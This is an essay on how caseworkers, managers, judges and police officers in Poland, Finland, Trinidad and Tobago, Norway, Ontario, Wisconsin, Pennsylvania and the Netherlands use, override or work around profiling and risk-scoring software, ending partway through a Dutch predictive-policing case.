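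A high alpha would have shown that the answers were correlated with each other, not that they predicted who would find work. The model also made little sense for the distance scale, because it implied that a hidden trait in Marta had caused her age and her address. Most countries that profile jobseekers predict an event, such as staying unemployed for a year, and can later check the prediction, but the Polish score predicted no event. The ministry never ran a standard test of whether the score measured what it was supposed to. Instead, it relied on the fact that caseworkers seldom changed the result, even though it had noted in its own reports that they avoided doing so.

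### Where the formula departed from the law

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur compared the law with the code by looking for the basis of each part of the formula in the statute and the regulation. They worked from the questionnaire, the staff handbook and internal reports and presentations that the ministry eventually released. They also drew on twelve interviews with people who had helped develop the system or draft the law, and on written answers from the ministry.

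Some of the departures came from turning a broad legal term into a list of answers. The regulation referred to a person's "reasons" for registering, but the questionnaire allowed only one main reason. "Readiness to adapt to labour market requirements" became a question about what the person could do to improve their chances, with answers that included moving house, working abroad and "undertake work without a contract". Polish labour law requires a written employment contract. According to the handbook, every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" was a good sign, so willingness to work illegally counted in a jobseeker's favour. Other options, such as a commute of more than an hour and a half, went beyond what the law could oblige a jobseeker to accept.

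The fixed points also replaced the case-by-case weighing that the regulation allowed. In Bovens and Zouridis's terms, the regulation only listed interests for officials to weigh, but the ministry turned it into a calculation.

The most serious departure from the law was a target that the law did not mention. The ministry had decided in advance that 20 per cent of jobseekers should fall into profile I, 60 per cent into profile II and 20 per cent into profile III. A statistician then set the formula to produce that split from the pilot data. An internal report justified this split by "practical, economic and strategic considerations". In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent without telling parliament or the public. It estimated that the change would affect the classification of more than a tenth of jobseekers, or hundreds of thousands of people. A jobseeker like Marta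 could therefore have changed profile even though her circumstances and the law had stayed the same.

The offices never came close to the new target. At the end of each year from 2015 to 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues report, about 2 per cent of jobseekers were in profile I, between 63 and 68 per cent in profile II and between 29 and 35 per cent in profile III. About twice as many people as planned were therefore in profile III, which offered almost no support. The formula would have produced the planned split only if later answers had resembled those used to set it. They may have differed because people with good prospects found jobs and left the register, or because caseworkers recorded answers differently, but it is impossible to tell from the totals which explanation is right.

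The ministry began work on profiling in June 2012 and had a first version of the questionnaire and its scoring by the end of January 2013. It tested the questionnaire in 24 offices that summer and finished it in December. It published the draft regulation with the list of factors only afterwards, on 30 December 2013. One participant recalled having no outline of the law "because it was top secret". The regulation largely described a tool that already existed, so the programmers could not have been translating it into code.

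Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that these choices were made mainly by the ministry's management and its labour market department, with help from staff at eight employment offices. This group settled the questions and the first set of points by discussion, and the statistician joined later with a narrow task. Research on system designers as hidden rule-makers would suggest a larger role for statisticians and programmers. The ministry wanted a smaller priority group and more control over local offices, which it could not command directly. Some of the office staff saw the formula as a way round a law that obliged them to help people who, in their view, did not want a job.

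The twelve participants were recalling past events and may overstate their own part or make their reasons sound clearer than they were, but the ministry's documents record the dates and the target shares. The finding may not apply to more complex systems, because officials could write this formula themselves when it only added up points, whereas a ministry that buys a machine-learning model depends much more on the people who build it.

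### What caseworkers did with the profile

Caseworkers could override the profile only if they entered a justification, while accepting it required none. In the first half-year they changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. More than half of the staff who did profiling never changed one, and in almost a third of the offices nobody did. The ministry noticed that caseworkers were reluctant to override profiles, and in November 2014 it added a list of standard reasons to make this easier. The override rate rose afterwards but stayed below 4 per cent.

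Caseworkers' own accounts help to interpret these low rates. In 2019 Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one randomly chosen caseworker in each of 190 offices and asked what they did when a profile seemed wrong:

| Corrected a profile that seemed wrong | Share of caseworkers |
|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Mostly | 40% |
| In half of cases | 9% |
| Mostly not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

A third of caseworkers therefore said that they usually or always left a result unchanged when they thought it was mistaken. The majority's answers are harder to reconcile with the logs. If "mostly", "half" and "mostly not" mean three-quarters, a half and a quarter of the time, caseworkers corrected about 58 per cent of the profiles they doubted. An override rate below 4 per cent would then mean that they doubted fewer than 7 per cent of all profiles. That is possible, but surprisingly low for a questionnaire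 with such obvious faults. Caseworkers may have overstated how often they made corrections, or dealt with their doubts before the profile appeared.

In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why caseworkers who criticised the algorithm were still reluctant to overrule it. They point to policy and organisational factors, including electronic surveillance, the role of local managers and working conditions. Having to justify an override made these pressures worse, because it took time while other jobseekers were waiting and left a named record that a supervisor could question.

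They also found that caseworkers used input adjustment to work around the system without openly correcting it. Marta's case shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the caseworker expects "not able to tell" to count heavily and thinks Marta would benefit from a course. The caseworker asks the question again, this time adding whether she could start on Monday if someone could sit with her mother. Marta says yes, the caseworker selects "immediately", and the software recommends profile II. The log records that the caseworker accepted the recommendation. A caseworker who wanted to spare Marta the threat of sanctions could instead have steered her into profile III. Caseworkers could not see the points, so they would have had to learn from experience which answers mattered.

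The form gave caseworkers plenty of room to do this. They were supposed to ask some questions without showing the possible answers, then fit what they heard into a fixed list. The list of obstacles to finding work had 23 options but no "other", and it omitted homelessness, a criminal record and other reasons that jobseekers had raised unprompted in the pilot. In the 2019 survey, 61 per cent of caseworkers said that in at least half of their interviews they met situations for which the list had no answer. Eighty-two per cent said they reworded questions that often, and 62 per cent said they changed the order that often.

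These figures don't measure input adjustment. Rewording a question counts as input adjustment only when the caseworker does it to reach a particular profile, and a survey question about wording can't show whether that was the reason. A caseworker may reword a confusing question only to get an accurate answer, and two-thirds of those surveyed agreed that jobseekers found some questions difficult. The research shows that some caseworkers adjusted inputs, but nobody knows how many profiles this changed.

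Jobseekers also had reasons to shape their answers. Anyone who refused profiling lost their registration, and the person asking the questions could penalise them. The results came from a conversation in which both sides knew the outcome mattered, though the ministry described them as standardised measurements.

In later work on the Polish system, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on cognitive limits such as automation bias and has neglected the setting in which officials work. She sorts the influences on oversight into four groups, and the facts above offer examples of each:

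- Policy: the statute promised help suited to individual needs while there was too little money to provide it.
- Organisation: local managers decided how to apply the policy and how much time caseworkers had.
- Professionalism: caseworkers differed over whether the decision was theirs to make.
- Technology: the software hid the points and demanded a justification only for disagreement.

The right remedy depends on why caseworkers accept the profile. Training against automation bias might help a caseworker who trusts the computer too much, but it would do little for one who thinks the profile is wrong and accepts it because an override takes time and attracts attention.

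### The Constitutional Tribunal and the end of profiling

Jobseekers had no separate right of appeal against their profile. In December 2016 the Commissioner for Human Rights, Poland's ombudsman, challenged this before the Constitutional Tribunal. He also argued that parliament could not let a minister decide which personal data the offices would use for profiling.

The minister replied that accepting help was voluntary and that a court could hardly review an unrecorded conversation between a caseworker and a jobseeker. Parliament's representative called profiling a technical step that courts could examine if the person later lost their registration, but he conceded that the statute gave the minister too much discretion. The data protection inspector agreed with the ombudsman about the data and added that consent meant little when people who refused lost their registration.

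In its unanimous judgment of 6 June 2018, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), the Trybunał Konstytucyjny struck down the provision that authorised the minister's regulation, with effect twelve months after publication. It held that the lack of a separate appeal was compatible with the constitution, so the caseworker's power to override remained the most direct remedy for a wrong profile, although caseworkers rarely used it.

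In their ruling, the judges objected mainly because personal data needed a statutory basis. They also remarked, in a passage that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur quote, that the questionnaire developed the regulation's factors and "therefore modifies them". Parliament could have met the main objection by moving the list of factors into the statute, without changing the points, the target shares or the answer about working without a contract.

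The government withdrew profiling in 2019. By then the Supreme Audit Office, which examines public spending, had called the exclusion of jobseekers in profile III from most programmes discriminatory and found that the lack of support helped to keep them unemployed.

### Finland: guidelines without a score

Legislation can also narrow an individual assessment, as a formula can. In Finland, the law on social assistance, the benefit of last resort, allows the authority to cut payments to someone who refuses work or a training measure without good reason. Until February 2026, the first cut could be up to 20 per cent and a repeated one up to 40 per cent. Each cut must leave enough for a dignified life, must not be otherwise unreasonable, and may last at most two months.

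Municipal welfare offices made these decisions until 2017, when the national benefits agency, Kela, took over. By 2022 people submitted about 80 per cent of applications online, and Kela's staff processed applications without meeting the applicant. *Challenges for individual assessment in digitalised welfare administration* (Tuomola and Saikkonen, 2026) examines three government bills and six versions of Kela's guidelines issued between 2017 and 2023. It sorts the instructions into those that prescribed one course of action and those that left room for judgement. The wording of the law on cuts did not change in that period, so changes in the guidelines were Kela's own.

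Under the 2017 version, a cut "may be lower" if 20 or 40 per cent would be unreasonable. In 2018 Kela told staff that the reduced amount would carry over by default into later decisions, which was hard to reconcile with the two-month limit. The 2021 version stressed careful consideration of each case and named vulnerable groups, but it defined neglect so broadly that almost any failure to act could count. In August 2023 Kela demanded discretion more firmly and removed the suggestion that cuts could continue. It also deleted the instructions on smaller cuts and the list of vulnerable groups, and allowed people to respond to a proposed cut only in writing.

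For someone receiving €500 a month, the law allowed a first cut of any amount up to €100. An official following the 2023 guidelines would in effect choose between €100 and nothing. The official still had to judge whether a cut was reasonable, but usually had only a file to work from and no instructions for making a smaller cut. Kela applied the cuts at flat rates, and their number rose sharply in 2023. Tuomola and Saikkonen conclude that the discretion granted by law may have been largely symbolic. They analysed documents and did not watch officials at work, so they cannot say how much of the increase came from the guidelines, the software or the pressure of mass processing.

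## Fieldwork in offices: traffic enforcement in Trinidad and Tobago, welfare in Norway and Ontario

Tuomola and Saikkonen could compare Kela's instructions with the law, but to learn how staff applied those instructions, they would have had to observe them at work. Ethnographers spend weeks or months in a workplace, observing routine work, shadowing officials through a shift, and interviewing them on the job, often about something that has just happened. Zacka did this kind of fieldwork while working as a receptionist, and other researchers have done similar fieldwork with police officers and judges.

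Observation can catch work that leaves no record. When a Polish caseworker reworded a question to steer a jobseeker into a different profile, the log recorded only that she had accepted the result. An observer at the next desk could have heard her ask the question again. Observation also corrects interviews, in which people tend to describe the official procedure and leave out habits they no longer notice. But officials may be more careful when watched, and managers decide which rooms and files the researcher sees.

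### Demerit points in Trinidad and Tobago

Leach (2026), in *AI-Mediated Systems and the Co-Construction of Decision-Making Practices*, studied UTurn, the computer system that Trinidad and Tobago uses to issue traffic tickets and count demerit points against drivers. Parliament introduced the points in a 2017 amendment to the Motor Vehicles and Road Traffic Act. UTurn connects the Transport Division, which licenses drivers, with the police, the courts and the post office, where drivers can pay fines. The government wanted safer roads. It also wanted less corruption, because newspapers and auditors had reported for decades on informal payments and tampered documents at the licensing office.

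Leach did the fieldwork between August 2022 and February 2024. He interviewed four senior managers and four members of the Traffic Enforcement Centre Unit, the back office that runs UTurn from day to day. The unit had more than twenty staff, but it handles confidential records, so he could speak to only one person for each main job. He also followed and interviewed twelve roadside staff. He observed for about 90 hours, roughly 70 in offices and 20 at roadside checks, and collected laws, manuals, photographs and letters that the system had generated.

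At a roadside check, an officer types the driver's permit number and date of birth into a handheld device and sees the person's licence classes, earlier tickets and any notices about demerit points. If the officer issues a ticket, the device prints it and the other agencies can see it at once. UTurn adds the demerit points to the driver's total. Managers explained that if the driver does not pay, the Transport Division can freeze their records, which stops the driver from doing any business with the licensing office.

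Disqualification takes longer. In one letter that Leach reproduces, the driver had collected twelve points in three years and another nine, for a total of 21. The Transport Division had sent an earlier notice on 12 October 2020, and the driver had not replied within the fourteen days allowed. The driver lost the licence for 24 months. UTurn blocks staff from disqualifying someone too early in this process. A separate letter explains how to get the licence back by completing a rehabilitation course, passing a test and paying a fee.

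The software could be programmed to cancel a licence as soon as the total reached the limit, but the law requires a notice, a written document and a named person who takes the decision. Each protects the driver in a different way. Drivers can use the fourteen days only if they know about them, so staff need proof that the notice was delivered. UTurn shows them when the postal service sent each letter and when the driver received it. Officers who stop a driver with an outstanding notice can also print it and hand it over once the command centre has confirmed it. A document that cites sections of the Act gives a court something to review, and drivers know whose decision to challenge if a named official is responsible.

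### Checking the system against the Act

Leach observed staff at the Traffic Enforcement Centre Unit checking UTurn's results against the Act and the office's usual practice, and regularly consulting each other about them. Yet staff often spoke as if UTurn made the decisions. One told him, "The system decides when to disqualify." Leach calls this way of talking "ventriloquism", meaning that people present a law or a machine as the author of something they are doing themselves.

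They had reason to check, because UTurn can apply the rules correctly to incorrect data. An officer might read a 6 as a 9, enter the wrong vehicle or check a duplicated permit, and a driver who had never received a ticket would then get points. One employee compared tickets with the vehicle register and sometimes found the right number plate listed with the wrong type of vehicle. When staff find such an error, they discuss it with a senior manager and the person who may have made it. A manager then overrides the system, which logs the error, the correction, the reason and the name of the person who made the change.

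These overrides differ from those in the Polish employment offices, where a caseworker who changed a profile was disagreeing with the ministry's formula. A manager who corrects a misread number plate accepts the rule and disputes only the facts. An override rate that combined the two kinds would be hard to interpret. The log is also better at recording who did something than why. Managers told Leach that staff had become more careful because they knew that UTurn recorded every click. That knowledge may also make staff reluctant to depart from the system even when they should.

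Only the Transport Commissioner may disqualify a driver, yet the post had become "more administrative". The division of work Leach describes may explain why. The Act sets the limit, UTurn adds up the points, and staff serve the notice and wait for an answer before the Commissioner decides. Unless the driver has sent a written explanation, the Commissioner has little to weigh and mainly has to check that the earlier steps took place. The Commissioner can also inspect the log of everything staff do in UTurn, which is a supervisor's task.

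In *Lavender*, an English court objected when a minister let a colleague decide for him. The Commissioner's position is different as long as parliament itself has set the consequence of reaching a given total, because applying that rule does not hand the decision to anyone else. The risk is that the Commissioner will sign cases where the driver has replied as quickly as the rest, which would defeat the purpose of the fourteen days allowed for a reply.

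Drivers now raise personal circumstances mainly after getting the ticket. One wrote on the online form for contesting tickets that there had been an emergency and that the officer had refused to listen. The form sends such cases to a court, which has the authority to consider the excuse. In Bovens and Zouridis's terms, some discretion has moved from the roadside to judges as well as to the people who wrote the software.

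### What managers claimed for UTurn

Managers said that UTurn had made ticketing faster, reduced corruption and saved lives, but Leach warns that senior staff in particular may have given favourable answers. Officers very probably write tickets faster than before, though estimates of the gain differ. One manager said that a ticket used to take seven or eight minutes and now took less than two, while the old time given on the ministry's website is 25 minutes.

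Another manager credited the system with the fall in road accidents in 2020 and 2021, the largest since 1956. Those were the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, when restrictions kept many people at home, so accidents would probably have fallen even without demerit points. Managers also gave a plausible explanation of how the system could reduce corruption, since an electronic ticket cannot go missing from a book and every entry carries a name and a time. Police arrested licensing staff during the study period, but employees told a newspaper that bribery continued. Leach arrived after the launch and could not observe the old paper system, so his comparisons depend on documents and on what people remembered.

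Managers also called UTurn artificial intelligence, though much of what Leach describes is software applying fixed rules: it adds points, compares a total with a limit, fills in a letter or freezes a record. The thesis describes the AI component as software that automates tasks and keeps the agencies' records synchronised. A manager involved in the publicity recalled that AI came up when the ministry had to explain how the system would work, and that the ministry then stressed the reduction in corruption. The use of fixed rules limits what the study can show about other systems, because staff can check a sum of points against the Act by hand but could not check a complex model's risk score that way.

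### Norwegian caseworkers and a suggestion they could ignore

Nav, Norway's labour and welfare administration, used a short list of rules to classify clients, but some of its caseworkers likewise thought that a robot or an AI was doing it.

Anyone who wants Nav's help to find work has a statutory right to a written assessment of their prospects, the help they need and whether their capacity to work is reduced. Since 2018 an algorithm has suggested how much help each new jobseeker needs, and a caseworker makes the decision. Andresen and Volckmar-Eeg (2023), in *Navs profileringsverktøy og Nav-veiledernes behovsvurderinger* ("Nav's profiling tool and Nav advisers' needs assessments"), set out how it works. Jobseekers choose a description of their situation, confirm their last job and answer yes or no to questions about health problems and other problems. The algorithm combines the answers with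 data from the employment register and applies these rules:

- If the person reports a health problem or another problem, such as language or family circumstances, it suggests an assessment of their capacity to work, which can lead to the most extensive help.
- If the person reports neither but is younger than 18 or older than 59, has not completed compulsory school, or has not worked continuously for more than six of the past twelve months, it suggests some help.
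- In all other cases it treats the person as self-reliant.

Two researchers spent two weeks at each of two offices in Oslo and two days at a third office elsewhere. They chose the Oslo offices because both had many immigrant clients and the two organised their work differently. They interviewed 55 managers and caseworkers at length and watched 26 of them assess clients. The fieldwork covered between 150 and 200 assessments, according to the project's final report, *Menneske og maskin* ("Human and machine"; Andresen and Nygaard, 2026). The researchers sat beside caseworkers before and after meetings with clients and asked them to explain each step. They stayed out of the meetings themselves, partly to protect the clients' privacy, so they knew the conversations only from the caseworkers' accounts.

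Some caseworkers had never heard of the algorithm. Others misunderstood it, including one who believed that the answer about health came from medical certificates in Nav's files. Many distrusted it because it relied on what jobseekers reported about themselves. One caseworker phoned people who had reported health problems and found that they had only had a cold when they registered. Another had a client who had ticked "other problems" because he was training to become a professional boxer and had no time for a job. Caseworkers worried more that immigrants might fail to mention a serious problem because they misunderstood a question or let a relative fill in the form, which was only in Norwegian.

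These caseworkers show little automation bias, but the algorithm still affected their clients because the offices used its result to help decide who would look at each person's file. Since January 2023 Nav has sent people between 30 and 59 whom it classes as self-reliant to a national unit that works online. Caseworkers feared that someone sent there by mistake could wait six months before anyone spoke to them. That unit was one of two teams that asked Nav to examine the algorithm. *Profilering av arbeidssøkere* ("Profiling of jobseekers"), by Eielsen, Grøtnæs and colleagues, reports on the review, which ran from May 2023 to December 2024.

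An override rate would have been misleading in these offices. It would count a caseworker who never looked at the suggestion as having followed it if she chose the same category, and as having rejected it if she chose a different one. The researchers could distinguish these cases from deliberate agreement or rejection because they saw what was on the screen and asked about it.

Workload also influenced which category caseworkers chose. A caseworker in a youth team said they often avoided the category for people who needed the most help, because choosing it meant writing a full assessment of the person's capacity to work. When time was short, they preferred to spend it with the young people. Someone reading only the file would conclude that these clients needed less help than they did.

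### The judgements that never reach the file

In *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments*, Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen (2025) use the same fieldwork to examine what caseworkers do between receiving information and making a decision. They found that caseworkers exercised discretion much earlier than the decision itself, in many small judgements about where to look and how to interpret what they found. Most accounts of discretion concentrate on the moment of choice.

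No single system held a client's whole history. Caseworkers searched three of Nav's own systems and the employment register, and some could also open the municipal records on social assistance. They also phoned colleagues and clients. Some read everything, while others went straight to the source they knew best. A caseworker who had previously handled sickness benefits, for example, would look hardest at health. The researchers found at least ten checklists and templates. Caseworkers looked for "red flags", signs of a serious difficulty, and "black holes", such as several years without work that the file didn't explain. They then interpreted what they found in light of the local job market and the client's home life.

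Two careful caseworkers could therefore reach different decisions about the same person because they had read different documents. If a regulator compared only the final decisions, the difference would look like a disagreement about how to apply the law.

Caseworkers recorded little of this reasoning in the file. Andresen and Nygaard report that they kept it in their heads, jotted down keywords or talked it over with a colleague, because they wanted to protect clients' privacy and knew that clients could read their files. They also faced limits on what they could enter about municipal services in a state system. As a result, the next caseworker often could not tell why a colleague had chosen a category. A court would have the same difficulty, as would a developer training a model on past cases, because the data contain the outcomes without the reasons.

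The project then built a prototype meant to record some of this reasoning. It summarises a client's history and marks red flags and black holes. The caseworker selects the facts that matter, and a language model suggests a category and drafts reasons using only those facts. The caseworker can change both. The researchers hoped this selection would keep irrelevant or prejudicial details away from the model.

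The design lets caseworkers do openly what Polish caseworkers did covertly. They can still adjust the input by selecting facts to obtain a particular category, but a reviewer can now see the selection. The design also has a weakness at the first step, because caseworkers choose from summaries and warnings that the system has already produced and are unlikely to select a fact that the summary omits.

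Andresen and Nygaard showed the prototype to sixteen Nav staff in four focus groups. Most thought it would save time and help them avoid missing something. They wanted to see the sources behind each statement and be able to overrule the result, and they feared that managers would use any time saved to give them larger caseloads. The clients in the test were fictional and the researchers had written the summaries by hand, so nobody had to deal with an incorrect summary. Some of the functions the groups discussed would be unlawful under Norway's current rules on sharing information.

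### Where digital tools enter a child protection case

Kvakic and Larsson studied Norwegian child welfare by talking to caseworkers in four focus groups, but did not observe them at work. They borrowed a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which a "warrant" is the rule that justifies moving from data to a conclusion. For example, a teacher reports that a child often comes to school hungry (data), the law requires the service to look into signs of neglect (warrant), and the caseworker opens an investigation (conclusion). A vague warrant leaves the caseworker more discretion.

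Bovens and Zouridis were mostly concerned with the warrant, which becomes rigid when programmers turn it into code. The online searches that Kvakic and Larsson describe change the data instead. Norway's Child Welfare Act sets time limits for an investigation but leaves largely open how to conduct it, so caseworkers have to decide, for example, whether a photograph from a private party can count as evidence. Phones and text messages had also made the caseworkers easier to reach, so they had to decide how available to be.

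Kvakic and Larsson warn that this could lead to discrimination. If one mother has a public profile and another does not, the service may learn much more about the first, even when the concerns about their children are identical. The caseworkers came from four of Norway's larger municipalities and had between a few months and more than thirty years of experience. A staff member recruited them, and they spoke in front of colleagues, so they may have been reluctant to admit to searches their employer would disapprove of. The study is good evidence that the new choices exist, but it cannot show how often caseworkers make them.

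### Working around the software in Ontario

Caseworkers in Ontario faced a more direct conflict between their software and the law. Raso (2017), in *Displacement as Regulation*, draws on a qualitative study of decisions in Ontario Works, the Canadian province's social assistance programme. She argues that new case-management software and its users reshaped one another. The software changed how caseworkers made decisions, and they found ways around it to give people what the law allowed.

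In an invented example of such a conflict, the regulations allow a payment for work boots, but the software releases it only after the caseworker enters the date the job began. The employer will not let the client start without boots, so the caseworker enters tomorrow's date and the client gets the money.

This is input adjustment, as in Poland, but the justification is different. A Polish caseworker who steered someone into another profile substituted her own judgement for the ministry's formula, whereas the caseworker in the example can point to a regulation that entitles the client to the payment. In her view, the software departs from the law, and an official who followed it would be refusing a lawful claim.

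The workaround still causes problems. The record now contains a false date, which an auditor may read as an error or as fraud. The people who could repair the software see a normal payment and have no reason to change anything. A client whose caseworker does not know the workaround gets no boots, despite having the same entitlement. The caseworker may also have misread the regulation. If she had reported the problem and asked a supervisor to authorise the payment, others could have checked her reading, but the client might have lost the job in the meantime.

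### When the screen counts as the law

In Trinidad and Tobago, officials had good reason to treat what the screen showed as the law. The Act set consequences for reaching a given number of points, and managers insisted that the software followed the legislation. "It is not arbitrary policy; it is the law," one manager told Leach. The letters cited the relevant sections, so staff could look them up. Polish caseworkers could not check their screens in this way, because the software hid the points.

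The staff who ran UTurn in Trinidad and Tobago went back to the Act when something looked wrong. They could do this because they knew what the Act required, had colleagues to ask, and had a manager with a recognised way to correct the record. Ontario's caseworkers also knew the rules but used workarounds to apply them. In Norway, Nav's caseworkers seldom needed to challenge the algorithm's output, since the law already required an individual assessment and left the decision to them. These differences suggest that officials' willingness to contradict a system depends heavily on whether they can see the rule behind it and whether their office gives them a practical way to act on that rule.

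That is a hypothesis based on a few workplaces that differ in many other ways. A traffic ticket is simpler than a decision about someone's capacity to work, and a small back office where everyone consults each other is unlike a large welfare agency. Leach describes the setting in detail so that readers can judge how closely it resembles their own, and he does not present his findings as universal. Such fieldwork can show that a practice exists and why it made sense to the people involved, but not how common it is elsewhere or whether the decisions would have been better without the system.

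Counting the overrides in UTurn's log would help with the first of these gaps. The log contains every override and the reason for it, so an analyst could work out how often managers corrected a misread permit and how often they changed a result for other reasons. The log would not include errors that nobody noticed, or cases in which an officer at the roadside listened to a driver's explanation and put the device away.

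## Judges and police officers who are given risk scores

Judges are likely to find it easier than most frontline officials to go against a computer's recommendation. They know the law behind the decision, no manager approves their rulings, and weighing doubtful evidence is part of their job. Police officers also use discretion throughout a shift, but they answer to a chain of command. If officials go against a system mainly when they understand the rule and have a practical way to act on it, judges would probably do so more openly than police officers.

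### How far a judge may rely on a score

Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's opinion for the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) set out how much a risk score may influence a sentence. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report, a background report for the judge, included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools. The sentences totalled eleven years, six of them in prison.

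Loomis argued that using COMPAS had denied him due process. The company kept its method secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy. The score also described a group of similar offenders rather than him, and it took his sex into account. The court rejected these arguments but restricted how judges may use the tool:

- A score may help a judge to divert a low-risk offender from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set conditions such as drug testing.
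- A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor on whether supervision would be safe.
- The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.
- The presentence report must warn the judge about the tool's weaknesses, including the secret method, possible bias against minority offenders and the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin.

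Chief Justice Roggensack added in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. To distinguish the two, the court in effect asked whether the sentence would have been the same without the score. At a hearing held after Loomis had challenged the sentence, the trial judge said it would have been, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Nobody else could check his answer, and a judge who has read a score cannot easily work out what he would have thought without it.

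The rule also gives judges a reason to keep quiet about scores. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. A judge who reads the score but leaves it out of the stated reasons is therefore less exposed to an appeal than one who explains how it mattered. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record when they consider it. She admitted that the Supreme Court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, since the lawyers on both sides could answer few of the court's questions.

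Green objects that the ruling leaves no way for the score to improve sentencing. This objection is strongest for the decision to imprison and weaker for the conditions of supervision, which the court allowed the score to influence.

The court reasoned that Loomis could verify the answers he had given, but *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the court did not address his inability to see how much each answer counted. Polish jobseekers could not see how much each answer counted in their profiles either.

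### Pennsylvania's instrument, which most judges never looked at

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature required the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk instrument, and from July 2020 criminal courts were instructed, not just permitted, to consult it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties about what they did with it, and also spoke to probation officers and commission staff.

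The instrument adds up points for characteristics such as age, sex and earlier convictions, to a maximum of 18. Someone under 21 gets five points for age and someone over 49 gets none. The commission received more than 100 public submissions on earlier versions, most of them hostile, and in response it stopped showing judges the score. Judges now see only a small box on the sentencing guidelines form. The box reads "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion that the judge order a presentence report, which the commission hoped would help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison.

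Only two of the 15 judges regularly looked at the box, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. One judge did not believe that the county used such an instrument and called a supervising judge during the interview to check. Another wondered whether the recommendation would arrive by email or as "a winter weather alert".

Most judges who ignored the box said it did not help them. They already had settled habits for ordering reports, some in every trial case, some only in serious ones and some almost never. Nearly half thought the reports added little, because in many counties they contained facts a judge could get by talking to the defendant. Following the recommendation could also do harm, since a report can take 60 days or more and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to impose eight more weeks in jail "because some computer program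 said so".

Because of these habits, an override rate would be as misleading here as in the Norwegian welfare offices. A judge who orders reports in every trial case would appear to follow every recommendation to seek more information, even without reading the box.

The mandate to consult failed because the procedure did not require judges to do anything. The software automatically printed its recommendation in every file. Most of these judges did not comply even symbolically, which would have required them to open the tool. If the legislature had made them confirm in writing that they had considered the recommendation, they would probably have added a standard sentence to each file, because they still would not have wanted help with the decision.

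Pruss approached 86 judges, and 17 per cent agreed to take part. She expects that these volunteers knew more about risk tools than their colleagues, so other judges may be even more likely to neglect the tools. She has campaigned against the use of such technology and prepared her questions with two consultants from the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, a campaign group. But the commission's own figures also suggest neglect, because judges did not change how often they ordered reports after the instrument was introduced.

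### Resistance under supervision

Before Pruss's study, *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) compared a large urban police department with a midsized criminal court, both in the United States. Brayne did long ethnographic fieldwork in the police department, which Pruss identifies as the Los Angeles police, and Christin did the same in the court. In both places, supporters justified algorithms as more objective and efficient than an official's gut feeling. Officers and legal professionals feared that the software would devalue their experience and let managers watch them more closely.

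Brayne and Christin found two main forms of resistance in both the police and the courts. One was foot-dragging, or using a tool as late and as little as possible. The other was data obfuscation, which Pruss explains as manipulating a system's data to make it useless. In an invented example, a patrol officer knows that managers compare officers' movements with the predicted crime areas, so she keeps a vague log to make the comparison useless. She wants to prevent the system from revealing anything about her work, whereas input adjustment is meant to produce a particular result in one case.

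Officers also supply some of the data that police systems use to assess people. Life & Letters (2020), a University of Texas magazine, describes the points system that Los Angeles police used to identify "chronic offenders", in which a known gang connection counted for five points. What officers choose to record can therefore change who is classed as a chronic offender.

Officers in the police department were under more direct pressure to use the software than legal professionals in the court, who could ignore it without consequences. Brayne and Christin attribute this to the stricter hierarchy and closer supervision in the police.

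They also argue that algorithms move discretion into less visible parts of an organisation, much as Bovens and Zouridis thought it moved to system designers. Pruss found unexpected support for this among Pennsylvania's probation officers, who have wide discretion in preparing presentence reports. In one county they even recommend a specific sentence, so the officer who writes the report may influence a defendant's sentence more than the instrument that suggested ordering it.

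### How Dutch intelligence officers replaced the predictions

In the Netherlands, data scientists at the national police built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which predicts where and when crimes such as burglary are most likely. It divides the country into small squares and estimates a probability for each one from 47 variables, including recent burglaries and average house prices. The method is logistic regression:

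probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇))

Each x is a fact about the square, and each b is a weight the software learned from three years of crime records. Squares with a high enough probability appear in colour on a map.

Police managers, who decide where to send patrols, did not look at the map themselves but left it to intelligence officers, back-office staff who had previously searched databases for colleagues and had little standing in the force. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, by Waardenburg and colleagues, follows these officers at one station over 31 months. It draws on 565 hours of observation and 33 formal interviews with intelligence officers, managers, patrol officers and data scientists.

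At first the intelligence officers copied every prediction into a list, which took 168 selections from a drop-down menu. Managers found the list too long to use. The officers then tried to find out why a square had turned red, because the reason affected what the police should do. A run of past burglaries might call for patrols, while a wealthy neighbourhood might need advice about locks. They asked the data scientists to show the reasons for each prediction, and one officer said that even the top three would help. The data scientists replied that the reasons were hard to get from the algorithm, and gave them the full list of variables.

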